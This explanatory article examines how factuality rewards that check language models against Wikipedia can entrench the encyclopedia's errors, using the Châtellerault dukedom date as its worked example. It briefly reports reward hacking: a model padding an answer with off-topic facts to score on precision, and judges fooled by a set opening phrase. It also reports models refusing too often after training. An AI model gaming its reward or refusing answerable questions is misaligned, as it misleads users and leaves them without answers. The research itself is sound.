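# Entrenched errors when a reference corpus becomes the ground truth for AI training

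## What it means to treat an encyclopedia as the truth

In AI training, an entrenched error is a false claim that the training procedure, or the way people source their facts, protects from correction. Such errors can arise when developers try to make a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots like ChatGPT, more factual by rewarding it for claims that agree with a trusted body of text, called the reference corpus. This is most often a copy of Wikipedia. Wikipedia is right far more often than it is wrong, so the reward mostly makes the model more accurate, but where an article is wrong, the model is rewarded for repeating the mistake. If Wikipedia editors later use text from such models as a source, the mistake can re-enter Wikipedia with a citation that appears to support it.

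In the English Wikipedia's article "Duke of Châtellerault", the infobox (the box of key facts beside the text) dates the creation of this French title to 1492. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* that this is 23 years too early. François de Bourbon-Montpensier, the first duke, received the duchy in 1515. He was born in 1492, and somebody probably typed his birth year into the wrong field. The running text of the same article has the right year. The wrong date was still there after the paper was published, as Bayer (2025) noted in *At least 80 million inconsistent facts on Wikipedia*, a review for Wikipedia's newsletter *The Signpost*.

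### Following the date round the loop

The rest of the date's journey is imagined, though each step has real counterparts.

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Engineers build one by running it over an enormous quantity of text and adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions are good. Any information the model has about French dukes is in those weights, not in stored documents. When the weights contain nothing definite about Châtellerault, the model can still produce a fluent sentence with a year in it.

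Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training. The model writes several answers to a question, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number (the reward), and the training software adjusts the weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. Training seeks the weights that maximize the average reward, E[r(x, y)], where x is a question and y is the model's answer, so it favors true answers only to the extent that r scores them higher than false ones.

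With a factuality reward, r comes from a verifier, a program (often a language model) that compares the answer with the reference corpus. The verifier first splits the answer into atomic claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information and make sense alone. "François de Bourbon-Montpensier was the first Duke of Châtellerault" is one such claim, and "the title dates from 1492" is another. For each claim, the verifier looks up passages in the corpus and classifies the claim as supported, refuted, or unsettled by them. Supported claims raise the reward. Methods differ in how they count claims and how they handle unsettled ones.

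The corpus is normally a snapshot taken on one date. Wikipedia changes constantly, and if the corpus changed with it, nobody could repeat an experiment. Semnani and colleagues froze theirs at November 1, 2024 for this reason. As a result, correcting an infobox today has no effect on a training run that uses last year's copy.

If the verifier retrieves the infobox, an answer with 1492 earns the reward and one with 1515 does not. If it retrieves the body of the article, the reverse is true. Semnani and colleagues chose this case to show a weakness in fact-checking systems, which usually assume that the corpus is consistent and so can stop searching at the first supporting passage. They found the dukedom example in FEVEROUS, a 2021 collection of claims with verdicts and evidence from Wikipedia. Of the claims labeled "supported" there, 7.3% conflict with something elsewhere in Wikipedia, and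 the label could have been the opposite if the evidence had come from a different article.

Châtellerault is a mild case, because the correct year appears somewhere in the corpus. If every page gave 1492, a model that answered with the correct year would never be rewarded.

The answer key for a training or test procedure is whatever the procedure counts as correct. It works much like the marking sheet for a school exam. If the sheet has a misprint, a pupil who learns the misprint gets a better grade than one who learns the subject.

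After the developer releases the model, a travel writer asks it for a short history of the town and publishes a guide that includes the date 1492. A Wikipedia editor notices that the date in the infobox has no footnote, searches for a source, finds the guide and cites it. The date now looks better supported, although nobody has checked it. This is circular sourcing, because the guide got the date, through the model, from the Wikipedia article that now cites it. Circular sourcing through Wikipedia was common enough long before chatbots to have its own name, citogenesis. The next snapshot of Wikipedia then includes the date with its new footnote.

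The footnote lacks independence. Two sources are independent if neither got the claim from the other and they did not both get it from a common source. Some of the evidence for the correct date has a similar weakness. WappenWiki's *Peerage of France*, a list on a heraldry wiki, correctly gives 1515 for the dukedom, but it is weak confirmation because whoever compiled the list may have used Wikipedia.

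### Why developers reach for a corpus

Reinforcement learning works best where answers can be checked easily and exactly, which is why it suits mathematics and programming so well. If a model answers that 17 × 23 is 391, a calculator can confirm it. If it writes a function that sorts a list, the training software can run the function on a thousand lists and check the results. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the ones before. These checks can miss errors (a set of tests may omit the one input on which a function fails), but they don't rely on anyone's claim that an answer is correct.

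No program can compute the year in which a king of France created a duchy. To verify it properly, someone has to consult the royal letters or a historian who has read them, which might take an afternoon. A training run can produce millions of claims. Historians are far more reliable than an infobox, but having them check that many claims would be too slow and expensive.

Developers use what people have already written as a stand-in for the facts. Wikipedia is the obvious choice because it is free, broad and easy to download, and researchers have relied on it for years. Semnani and colleagues describe three uses in their field: it is training text for language models, the ground truth for systems that look up passages before they answer, and the source of the official answers in many question-answering and fact-checking tests.

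The demand for some such stand-in has not gone away as models have improved. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark of factual questions in fields such as law, health and business. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 revision, one of the scores is a "hallucination rate":

incorrect answers / (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

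The rate covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly. It is the share of those questions on which the model guesses wrong instead of admitting that it doesn't know. A model that gets 60 questions out of 100 right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20 has a rate of 50%, although only a fifth of all its responses are false.

On this measure, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 4% and its Gemini 4 Carbon 11%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at its maximum effort setting, scored 59% in November 2026, meaning that it guessed more often than not when it lacked the answer. Yet only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 got more of the questions right, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

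Developers can evidently reduce it. In September, on the older version of the questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a fall from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The revision dropped questions that had become too easy, so the 51% and the 59% are not directly comparable. Artificial Analysis (2025) traced the habit to the way people grade models. If a right answer gains a point and a wrong one loses nothing, a model gets the best expected score by attempting every question.

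A factuality reward can discourage guessing by penalizing unsupported claims, but it needs an answer key, and a model can lower its hallucination rate by learning the key's errors. A model that used to invent a different year for the dukedom each time, and now answers 1492 each time, has stopped guessing. But if 1492 is an error from Wikipedia, a test whose key also came from Wikipedia would mark it correct.

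### What Wikipedia's standard covers

Wikipedia's verifiability policy, as worded in April 2024, requires that other people be able to check that information comes from a reliable, published source. Wikipedia's editors have never offered to certify that the information is true. An editor who is certain of a fact but can't cite a publication has to leave it out. Where reliable sources disagree, the article should present each one's position in proportion to its weight, without picking a winner.

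An older version of the policy was blunter: "the threshold for inclusion is verifiability, not truth". MIT Technology Review's *The Privilege of Being Wrong* (2008) summarized an article in which Simson Garfinkel argued that truth on Wikipedia is therefore "received truth", the consensus view of a subject. Some Wikipedians dislike that reading. Wikipedia's essay *Verifiable but not false* denies that the policy's phrase ever meant indifference to truth, and another, *Verifiability, and truth*, says content should fit the known facts as well as the sources. Both essays are contributors' opinions and are not binding.

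The policy works well for an encyclopedia that strangers write together, because a volunteer who could never judge a question about the French peerage can still check a footnote against the book it cites. But a claim that Wikipedia supports isn't always true, and a true claim isn't always in Wikipedia. Wikipedia supports the 1492 date, which is false, and it deliberately excludes a historian's archival discovery, even a correct one, until someone publishes it. A reward tied to Wikipedia can therefore fail a correct claim because the encyclopedia lacks it or has it wrong. The model may learn to keep quiet when the claim is missing, but it is rewarded for stating a falsehood only when Wikipedia has the claim wrong.

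A verdict of "supported" implies truth only if the original source is correct, the article reports it faithfully, the snapshot postdates any correction, and the verifier finds the relevant passage and interprets it correctly. Wikipedia's policy covers how the article is sourced and written, but not how a developer uses it afterwards.

Even at the beginning the protection is uneven. The policy requires a footnote for quotations, for contentious matter about living people, and for anything that someone has challenged or is likely to challenge. A routine date in an infobox is none of these, so it can go without a footnote for years. Once an editor has supplied a source in good faith, anyone who wants to remove the claim must explain what specifically is wrong with it or with its source. That is a reasonable way to keep the peace among editors, but it also means that a circular footnote helps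 keep an error in place.

In principle, the policy prevents circular sourcing at the last step, when a claim that came from Wikipedia is cited back into it. Editors may not cite Wikipedia articles in any language (except when Wikipedia is itself the topic), websites that copy them, or publications that rely on material from Wikipedia. They should instead confirm that the sources behind the article support the claim, and cite those sources.

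In practice, the policy depends on editors being able to tell where a publication got its facts. They can easily recognize a website that copies an article word for word, but a travel guide whose author asked a chatbot is much harder to spot, because the wording is new and the author may not know that the date came from Wikipedia through the reward used to train the chatbot. Still, the policy excludes most self-published sites, so an alert editor would reject many of the places where unchecked AI text appears. The dangerous case is a reputable newspaper or publisher that has let through a sentence of unchecked AI text.

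### Three questions for the evidence

Whether any of this does much harm depends on three matters of fact, and an answer to one is no answer to the others.

Semnani and colleagues estimate that at least 3.3% of the facts in the English Wikipedia contradict another fact in it. This is not an error rate, because the count includes some true statements. When two statements conflict, one may well be right, as the body of the Châtellerault article is. The count also misses every error on which all the pages agree, and those are the errors a verifier cannot catch. Finding them requires comparing articles with evidence from outside Wikipedia.

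Training a model against the corpus does not automatically entrench the corpus's errors in the model. The model's earlier training text has usually covered a subject many times before any verifier scores its answers. If most of that text gave a date as 1515, a few rewards for the corpus's incorrect 1492 may not outweigh it. The rewards might also teach a more general habit, such as leaving out uncertain dates, with little effect on any particular date. If a finished model gives the wrong year, that alone doesn't show that the rewards caused the error, since the year could have come from the earlier text. A better test would be to put known errors into the answer key and compare the model's answers before and after training.

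For the error to get back into the corpus, someone has to publish the model's text, an editor has to accept that publication as a source, and other editors have to let it stand. Wikipedia keeps each article's history, which often shows that a claim appeared there before the source now cited for it existed. It is harder to show that the source's author got the claim from a language model, and harder still to show that a factuality reward led the model to repeat it, since the model may simply have learned it from the article during training.

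## How factuality rewards check a model against Wikipedia

The design of a factuality reward affects which of a corpus's errors reach the model. Most designs descend from FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues published in 2023 as a way to grade finished text. FActScore splits a text into atomic claims, looks each one up in Wikipedia and reports factual precision, the share of claims that Wikipedia supports. Its usual test is to ask a model for biographies of people whose names come from Wikipedia. If a biography makes 20 claims and Wikipedia supports 15, its precision is 75%.

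Researchers soon used such grades for training. They had a model write several answers to each question, graded them, and paired a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one. They then trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better answer more probable and the worse one less so. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) at Meta tried this method with a newer grader that searches the web. On the small model Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning followed by DPO raised average precision from 45.0% to 67.8%. However, a judge model preferred the new answers to the original model's only 37.8% of the time.

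In this recipe, researchers grade the answers only once, before training, so mistakes that the model picks up during training are never graded. Newer methods use reinforcement learning and grade new answers throughout training.

### From an answer to a number

For example, an answer might contain the sentence "François de Bourbon-Montpensier, born in 1492, became the first Duke of Châtellerault in 1515." A language model splits it into three claims: François was born in 1492, he was the first Duke of Châtellerault, and he received the title in 1515. Each claim has to give his name, because the verifier receives it without the others. If the splitter drops a detail, no later step checks it.

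The next step is to find evidence, often with simple tools. BM25, a common search formula, ranks passages by how many of the claim's words they contain and gives rare words more weight. *Beyond Math and Code* (Fan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested its models with a version of FActScore that finds the one Wikipedia article that best matches a claim and then takes the three best passages from that article. As with the dukedom, the verdict can depend on which article the search finds.

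The verifier then compares the claim with the passages. It can be a large language model or a smaller natural language inference model, which estimates how likely one text is to follow from another. A claim counts as supported if its score is above a chosen cut-off. A low cut-off accepts claims that the passage only partly supports, while a high one rejects true claims in unfamiliar wording. Some methods also give less weight to unstable verdicts. *FARCA* (2026), for example, removes the best evidence and measures how much the score changes.

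Finally, the training software uses the rewards to adjust the model. Most of the newer methods do this with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward for answer i and A_i is its advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If two of four answers get a reward of 1 and two get 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If all four get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Most methods also subtract a penalty when the model drifts far from its original behavior, which helps preserve its other abilities.

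### KnowRL

Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025) designed *KnowRL* for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a model can earn it with invented reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. KnowRL therefore also checks the atomic claims in the reasoning against the English Wikipedia as it stood on November 1, 2023.

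In the current version of the paper, from April 2026, the reward is a sum:

R = R_format + R_correct + R_fact

R_format rewards the model for laying out its answer in the required format. R_correct is +2 if the final answer matches the official one, +1 if the model declines to answer, and −1 if the answer is wrong. R_fact is the share of claims in the reasoning that Wikipedia supports.

Suppose the reasoning makes five claims and Wikipedia supports four of them, so R_fact is 0.8. Leaving the format aside, the model's total reward is 2.8 if its final answer is right, 1.8 if it declines to answer and −0.2 if it is wrong. Each supported claim adds 0.2, so the model loses 0.2 when it makes a true claim that Wikipedia has wrong. The final answer affects the reward much more, and the official answers in many question sets also come from Wikipedia, as Semnani and colleagues noted.

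In an earlier version of the paper, a right answer earned a flat +2. A wrong answer earned −1 plus a fact reward, which was the number of supported claims divided by 15, capped at 1. Unsupported claims did not lower the reward, and a model could offset the −1 for a wrong answer by making 15 supported claims. Under the current formula, adding claims raises the fact reward only if Wikipedia supports a larger share of the new claims than of the existing ones.

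On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, KnowRL cut one model's wrong answers from 78.00% to 57.67%. This is a drop of 20.3 percentage points, or about a quarter of the original wrong answers, though Ren and colleagues (2026) call it a 20.3% reduction in the abstract of the published version. Over the same training, refusals rose from 20.33% to 40.67%. That leaves about 1.7% right answers before and after, so the model made fewer false statements without getting more questions right.

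The check against Wikipedia can't explain this improvement by itself, because wrong answers did not fall when Ren and colleagues used the fact reward without the correctness reward. Much of the improvement probably came from giving the model 1 point for declining to answer. A model with probability p of being right earns 3p − 1 points on average by guessing, so guessing beats declining only if p is above two-thirds.

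Fan and colleagues reran KnowRL on four small models and found that it lowered accuracy on all five of their question sets. After longer training, one of the models refused 26,868 of 40,964 questions. They count a refusal as a failure, which penalizes a method meant to make models admit ignorance, and their own method competes with KnowRL. Still, the rerun shows that a model trained this way can learn to refuse too often.

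### CorVer

Checking claims with a language model takes time, and training needs many checks. Fan and colleagues calculate that a small run of 100 updates, with 3 questions per update, 16 answers per question and 5 sentences per answer, would need 24,000 checks. They also suspect that a judge trained on much the same text as the model may lack the same facts and so accept the model's mistakes. In their examples, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini accepted a wrong ZIP code for Ronkonkoma, New York, and a wrong actress in the cast of the film *Grown Ups*.

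RLFH, which Xueru Wen and colleagues published in 2025, looks especially vulnerable to this problem because the model in training also judges its own claims, though it judges them against retrieved evidence. RLFH adds a reward for informativeness, which discourages empty refusals and very short answers.

Fan and colleagues' own method, CorVer (short for "corpus verify"), has no judge. For each sentence, a small language model extracts a subject, a relation and an object. From "Michigan won the championship by defeating Seton Hall", it extracts *Michigan*, *defeated* and *Seton Hall*. CorVer discards the relation and counts the places in a fixed Wikipedia snapshot where the words "Michigan", "Seton" and "Hall" occur near each other. "Near" is generous here, since the limit is 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The count determines the reward:

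| Times subject and object occur together | Reward for the sentence |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 |
| 1 to 4 | −0.1 |
| 5 to 19 | 0 |
| 20 or more | +0.1 |

Michigan and Seton Hall occur together 389 times, so the sentence gets +0.1. A sentence with no usable pair gets 0. The training software applies each sentence's reward only to the words in that sentence, so a model can learn from both good and bad sentences in the same answer. CorVer also gives +2 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong answer or a refusal, plus a score for format.

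To test whether the counts track truth, the researchers checked 700 sentences that Llama 3.1 8B had written in answer to factual questions. They sampled sentences from each range of counts, labeled them by hand using web searches, and settled disagreements by majority vote. The share of correct sentences rose steadily with the count, from 24% at zero to 81% at 20 or more.

The signal is useful but noisy. In the audit, 19% of the sentences that would have earned the top reward were false, and 24% of those that would have received the harshest penalty were true. The paper includes an answer about the Philadelphia Flyers, an ice hockey team, in which CorVer penalized one false sentence and rewarded another. The穿 penalized sentence named an invented governor of Pennsylvania, "Philipp Mehldau", and received −0.2 because that name never occurs near "Pennsylvania" in the snapshot. The other sentence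 had the Flyers beating the Buffalo Sabres in game 5 of the 1975 final on May 19. They won in game 6 on May 27, but the sentence earned +0.1 because CorVer checked only the two teams.

CorVer discards the relation, so it can't check who did what to whom. "Seton Hall defeated Michigan" is false, but it leads to the same search and the same count of 389. The researchers tried restoring the relation by searching again with its words added when a pair had a count of at least 20, and lowering the reward to −0.05 if that search found nothing. The trained model's accuracy on TriviaQA, a large set of quiz questions, was worse with this change, at 61.34% against 66.19% for the simpler rule. The extra search only matches words, so it may have penalized many true sentences that Wikipedia phrases differently.

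Fan and colleagues trained six models with 3 to 14 billion weights and tested each on five sets of questions. Accuracy improved in all 30 combinations, by 1.0 to 17.6 percentage points. Much of the improvement came from the Wikipedia counts, at least on the smallest model, a version of Llama 3.2. Its accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 57.84% to 59.61% with the correctness and format rewards alone, and to 66.19% with the counts added. Training took less than a fifth as long as with the fastest of the four rival methods. The researchers trained each configuration only once, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

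A model's answers can improve without it making fewer false claims. Fan and colleagues also ran their version of FActScore on 1,000 pieces of reasoning by the smallest model. Supported claims rose from 1,292 to 1,443 after training, while claims the test could not confirm barely changed, from 251 to 255. The test also relies on an April 2023 copy of Wikipedia, so it would miss errors the model had learned from there.

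CorVer is less exposed than KnowRL to an isolated error. A pair has to occur together at least 20 times to earn the top reward, so a mistake in one infobox is not enough. The same rule penalizes a true fact that Wikipedia mentions only once or twice. Fan and colleagues acknowledge this penalty, and also that frequent pairs can occur in false claims.

The Châtellerault date shows how true sentences can also support a false claim. François was born in 1492, so an article about him can correctly place that year near the name of his duchy. Without the relation, CorVer can't distinguish such a passage from one saying that the dukedom dates from 1492, so the accurate passage raises the count for the false claim.

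### Rewards that search the web

Other methods look for evidence in web pages, which may include Wikipedia articles. The most clear-cut is the binary retrieval-augmented reward in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025). An answer earns 1 if the verifier finds no contradiction between it and the retrieved pages, and 0 otherwise. The verifier checks the whole answer at once instead of splitting it into claims.

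The researchers took their training questions from real conversations between people and OpenAI's chatbots. Before training began, they ran a Google search for each question and saved up to 10 pages, so these pages are also a snapshot. They dropped questions with fewer than three pages, reasoning that so little evidence would rarely expose a mistake.

Training reduced the share of false claims in long answers by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 61.9% to 37.5%. On short questions, where the model could say "I don't know", wrong answers fell from 60.6% to 27.6%. Its biographies shrank from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed (8.8 before and 8.6 after). When it had to guess, it got 20.6% of questions right on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and things, compared with 20.2% before training. This is good evidence that the model had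 learned to leave out doubtful claims and had not lost much knowledge.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta chose a graded reward instead. The verifier splits the answer into claims and runs Google searches for evidence while training is under way. If it extracts T claims and finds F of them supported, the reward for a properly formatted answer is

R = F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ · [1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer, otherwise 0]

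The first term is precision, slightly adjusted to avoid dividing by zero. The second rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance and general quality. The constants λ and μ weight these last two terms. In the group's main model, λ was 0 and μ was 0.1, so an answer with 8 supported claims out of 10 earned 8/11, or about 0.73, plus 0.1 if the judge preferred it.

The reward includes the judge because a model can score well on precision without being useful. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes was replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. A reward for precision and detail without the judge produced the most accurate answers of any version, at 74.5%, but another model preferred them to the original model's answers only 36.9% of the time. With the judge included, the main model's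 precision rose from 45.0% to 68.1%. It also made 23% more supported claims per answer, and its answers were preferred 54.4% of the time.

Both rewards have become standard points of comparison, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses them as its two baselines. They treat a true claim that the search fails to confirm differently. Under Meta's reward, the claim lowers the precision score, which encourages the model to favor facts that are easy to find online. The binary reward doesn't penalize the claim, because nothing contradicts it, or an invented detail that no page mentions, for the same reason.

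Searching the web gives some protection against a mistake in Wikipedia, because another page may have the correct figure. But the binary reward may not favor the correct figure even when the search finds both versions. If one saved page dates the dukedom to 1492 and another to 1515, either date contradicts one of the pages. A strict verifier would give both answers 0, and the model could get 1 only by leaving out the date. Meta's reward could accept either date, depending on which page the verifier relied on.

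The protection also depends on the pages being independent sources. Many websites repeat Wikipedia, so ten search results that agree can all come from one source. A search also returns pages that are less carefully edited than Wikipedia. Live searches are also hard to repeat. Anyone can download an old Wikipedia dump and look up the passage behind a wrong verdict, but the results of a past Google search are gone unless somebody saved them.

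### What developers disclose

All the results above come from research on small models, mostly with 3 to 14 billion weights. They show that factuality rewards can work, but they don't show how companies train the chatbots that most people use.

Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3 describes how the company taught the model to recognize what it did not know. Meta took passages from the model's pretraining text, had the model write questions about them, and used Llama 3 to grade its answers against the passages. Where the answers were consistently informative but wrong, Meta trained the model to refuse. The grading therefore relied on the original training data, including any errors in it, although Meta used the grades to teach refusals and not the facts themselves.

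A more recent example is *Baichuan-M3* (2026), the technical report on a medical model from the Chinese company Baichuan. It describes a reward that penalizes atomic claims when they fail verification. Baichuan groups and weights the claims instead of simply using the share that fail, so that repeating a point doesn't distort the score. The penalty also varies with how well the answer does on the medical task, so that the pressure to avoid errors doesn't interfere with learning to reason about patients.

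Neither document reveals how OpenAI, Anthropic or Google train their leading models to be factual, or whether any of them rewards agreement with Wikipedia. Published hallucination rates don't reveal this either, because a company could lower its rate by rewarding refusals, or by checking answers against the web or an encyclopedia.

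## What theory predicts when the answer key is wrong

How much a verifier's mistakes harm training depends mostly on whether they vary from one check to the next or fall on the same claims every time. A model can still train well despite many varying mistakes, but even a few that recur on the same claims can lead it to learn falsehoods.

### Why an average error rate misleads

Suppose a verifier gives a reward of 1 to each claim it accepts and 0 to each claim it rejects. It wrongly rejects true claims at rate a and wrongly accepts false ones at rate b. On average a true claim then earns 1 − a and a false one earns b. The difference between them is the reward gap:

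gap = (1 − a) − b = 1 − a − b

A perfect verifier has a gap of 1. One that accepts 80% of true claims and 30% of false ones has a gap of 0.5, so true claims still get more reward on average, but the signal is half as strong.

Statisticians call this quantity Youden's index. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used it to work out what an unreliable verifier does to GRPO, the training method that compares each answer with others to the same question. They sorted the answers to a question into good and bad, and derived an equation for p, the probability that the model gives a bad one:

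dp/dt = −η · (gap / σ) · p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except the gap is positive, so the sign of the gap decides which way the model moves. While a + b is below 1, the gap is positive and bad answers die out, so errors change how fast the model learns but not where it ends up. At exactly 1 the rewards carry no information, and above 1 the good answers die out.

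That is reassuring if the errors are random. With a and b both at 20%, a true claim checked 100 times gets about 80 points and a competing false claim gets about 20. But if the verifier relies on a Wikipedia page that is wrong, it repeats the same error on every check, so the true claim gets 0 points and the false one gets 100. For that claim, a and b are both 1, and the gap is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.

Two verifiers that are each wrong 3% of the time on a set of 100 questions can have different effects on training. The first makes its mistakes at random, so the gap is 0.94 on every question and the model should eventually get all 100 right. The second is always right on 97 questions and always wrong on the other three. Its average gap is also 0.94, or (97 − 3) / 100, but on those three questions training pushes the model toward the wrong answer, and more training pushes it further. A developer who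 knows only that a verifier is 97% accurate can't tell which kind it is.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and likewise concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. The worst damage came from errors that a model can trigger at will, such as a judge that approves any answer with a certain opening phrase. A model can use that trick on every question, whereas "1492" earns a reward only when the question is about this dukedom. Errors in a reference corpus should therefore produce scattered wrong facts, not the general collapse that such a trick can cause.

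Some of the studies in the review found that models still learn mathematics well when the rewards are wrong on a large share of the questions. Wrong rewards probably do more harm when the questions are about facts. A model that learns a method from correctly graded problems can apply it to a problem with a wrong answer in the key, but it can't work out when a king created a particular dukedom from questions about other dukedoms.

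A developer also can't fix the problem by adjusting for average error rates, because an adjustment that treats every question alike can compensate for a weak signal but can't reverse the signal on the three questions where it points the wrong way. Gupta and Joshi report that one such correction failed on wrong reference answers even when the researchers gave it the true error rates.

### The dukedom in numbers

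The Châtellerault contradiction that Semnani and colleagues found makes a convenient worked example. Suppose a model is already mostly right about the date: of 16 sampled answers, 12 say 1515 and four say 1492. The verifier reads the infobox, so the 12 correct answers get 0 and the four wrong ones get 1. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. The advantages are

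for 1515: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

for 1492: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73

Training makes the correct answers less probable and the wrong ones more probable. This happens even though most of the answers are correct, because GRPO gives each of the rarer wrong answers three times as much weight as each correct one. If only one answer in 16 had said 1492, its advantage would have been 3.87. An answer of 1500 would have earned a reward of 0, like 1515, so training pushes the model toward Wikipedia's particular mistake and away from every other date, including the right one.

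All of this depends on which passage the verifier finds:

| Passage the verifier finds | Reward for 1515 | Reward for 1492 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The running text | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| The infobox | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Whichever passage agrees with the claim | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last row is a real possibility with keyword search, since searching for a claim that contains "1492" favors passages that contain "1492". Both dates then pass, and the model learns nothing from the question. If the search varies and finds the infobox with probability t, the gap is 1 − 2t, and the correct date is favored whenever t is below one half. When every page in the corpus has the wrong date, t is 1 for any search.

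A binary reward that penalizes only contradictions also gives full marks to an answer that omits the date. If eight answers give 1515, four give 1492 and four omit the date, the first eight each have an advantage of −1 and the other eight each have +1. Training still moves the model away from the truth, but as much toward omitting the date as toward giving the wrong one.

### What would make the prediction fail

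Training can't reinforce an error the model never produces. If all 16 answers give 1515, they all score 0, and training favors none of them. If the model gives the wrong date with probability p, the chance that at least one of 16 answers contains it is 1 − (1 − p)^16. That is 99% if p is 25%, 15% if p is 1%, and 1.6% if p is 0.1%. Rad and colleagues present this as a limit on what reinforcement learning can teach, because a model can't improve on a question it never answers correctly. The same limit makes a model unlikely to learn the wrong date if it already gives the correct one almost every time.

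Even an error that does turn up grows slowly if it starts out rare. With a gap of −1, the equation above reduces to

dp/dt = η · [p(1 − p)]^(3/2)

which is training with a perfect verifier run in reverse. According to this equation, an error that the model makes a quarter of the time initially gains probability about 80 times as fast as one it makes 1% of the time. Each rare answer has a larger advantage, but far fewer of them appear. Corpus errors should therefore do most harm on obscure subjects, where the model was unsure to begin with.

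The usual penalty on drift from the model's original behavior can also hold an error back. In the simplest version, the software maximizes the average reward minus β times a measure of the drift. The best possible model under that rule has

new odds = old odds × e^(difference in reward / β)

If β is 0.5 and the difference in reward is 1, the odds of the error grow by a factor of about 7.4. A model that started out giving 1492 in 25% of its answers ends up giving it in 71%. One that started at 0.1% ends at about 0.7%, so the penalty largely prevents the error. With β at 0.05, however, the factor is nearly 500 million, and given enough training both models give 1492 almost every time.

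The equation describes a long series of small updates on one question, but a real run may include that question only once or twice, so the model may not get enough training on it. The date may also be one claim among many, and in KnowRL such a claim counts for much less than the final answer. The date matters more if it is the final answer and the official answer came from Wikipedia.

Gupta and Joshi found that random errors can also lower a model's final accuracy when the amount of training is fixed or drift is penalized. If the errors halve the speed of learning, for example, a model that stops training on schedule doesn't catch up.

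### When agreement is evidence

An obvious defense against one bad page is to ask for several sources. How much that helps depends on whether they are independent.

Suppose a source is four times as likely to state a claim if the claim is true as if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 4. If the odds start even, one such source raises them to 4 to 1 in favor, a probability of 80%. Three independent sources raise them to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or 98.5%. If the second and third sources copied the first, the odds stay at 4 to 1.

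The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave the general argument while asking how a layperson should choose between experts who disagree. One tempting answer is to count the experts on each side. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, tested it with the case of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. For a claim H and two people X and Y who both believe it, the combined likelihood ratio is

[P(X believes H | H true) / P(X believes H | H false)] × [P(Y believes H | X does, H true) / P(Y believes H | X does, H false)]

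The second bracket is what Y adds once we know about X. If Y blindly follows X, both probabilities in the bracket are 1, so Y adds nothing, even though Y is exactly as reliable as X.

Goldman also points out that Y's agreement can add nothing even if Y doesn't copy everything. Suppose a website repeats 40% of Wikipedia's dates, choosing them without regard to whether they are true. It repeats a true date with probability 0.4 and a false date with the same probability. The ratio is still 1, so the website's agreement is no evidence that a date is right. Goldman calls such a source a "non-discriminating reflector".

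A source that took its claim from another source can still add evidence if its author checked the claim. Suppose a travel writer takes dates from a chatbot, looks them up, and repeats 90% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones. The second bracket is then 0.9/0.3 = 3, and the odds rise from 4 to 12. An author who worked from the royal letters instead of the chatbot could add more, because doing so avoids the original mistake.

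Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that the principle isn't true in general and that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. The principle can mislead a reader who doesn't know how good the original source is. If careful people decide whom to follow, the number of followers is some evidence that the source is reliable. But this is little help with text from chatbots, because a travel writer who asks a chatbot for a date has chosen the chatbot, perhaps for its convenience, and not the source behind it.

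The same arithmetic applies inside a verifier. CorVer, which rewards a sentence when its subject and object often occur together in Wikipedia, treats 20 passages as better support than five, even if an editor pasted the same sentence into all 20. Using several judge models may help less than it seems. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models, used as judges, provided only about two votes' worth of independent information. If each vote had a likelihood ratio of 4, nine independent votes would give odds of 262,144 to 1, and two would give 16 to 1. Some algorithms try to detect copying from the mistakes that sources share, but simply counting the sources that agree does not correct for copying.

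### When errors feed back

The discussion so far has treated the corpus as fixed, but a database's errors can also become the basis for new entries. Biologists were among the first to model this process. Laboratories can sequence a protein much faster than they can find out what it does, so databases often describe a new protein by copying the description of a similar one. A mistake can then pass down a long chain of copies.

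In 2002, Walter Gilks and colleagues developed a probabilistic model of how annotation errors spread as database entries are copied from one another, which they called percolation. *Percolation of annotation errors through hierarchically structured protein sequence databases* (Gilks, Audit and colleagues, 2005) extended the model to databases with several levels. As a simple illustration of how errors accumulate, if each copying step introduces a new error 5% of the time and nobody corrects anything, about 40% of descriptions are wrong after ten steps.

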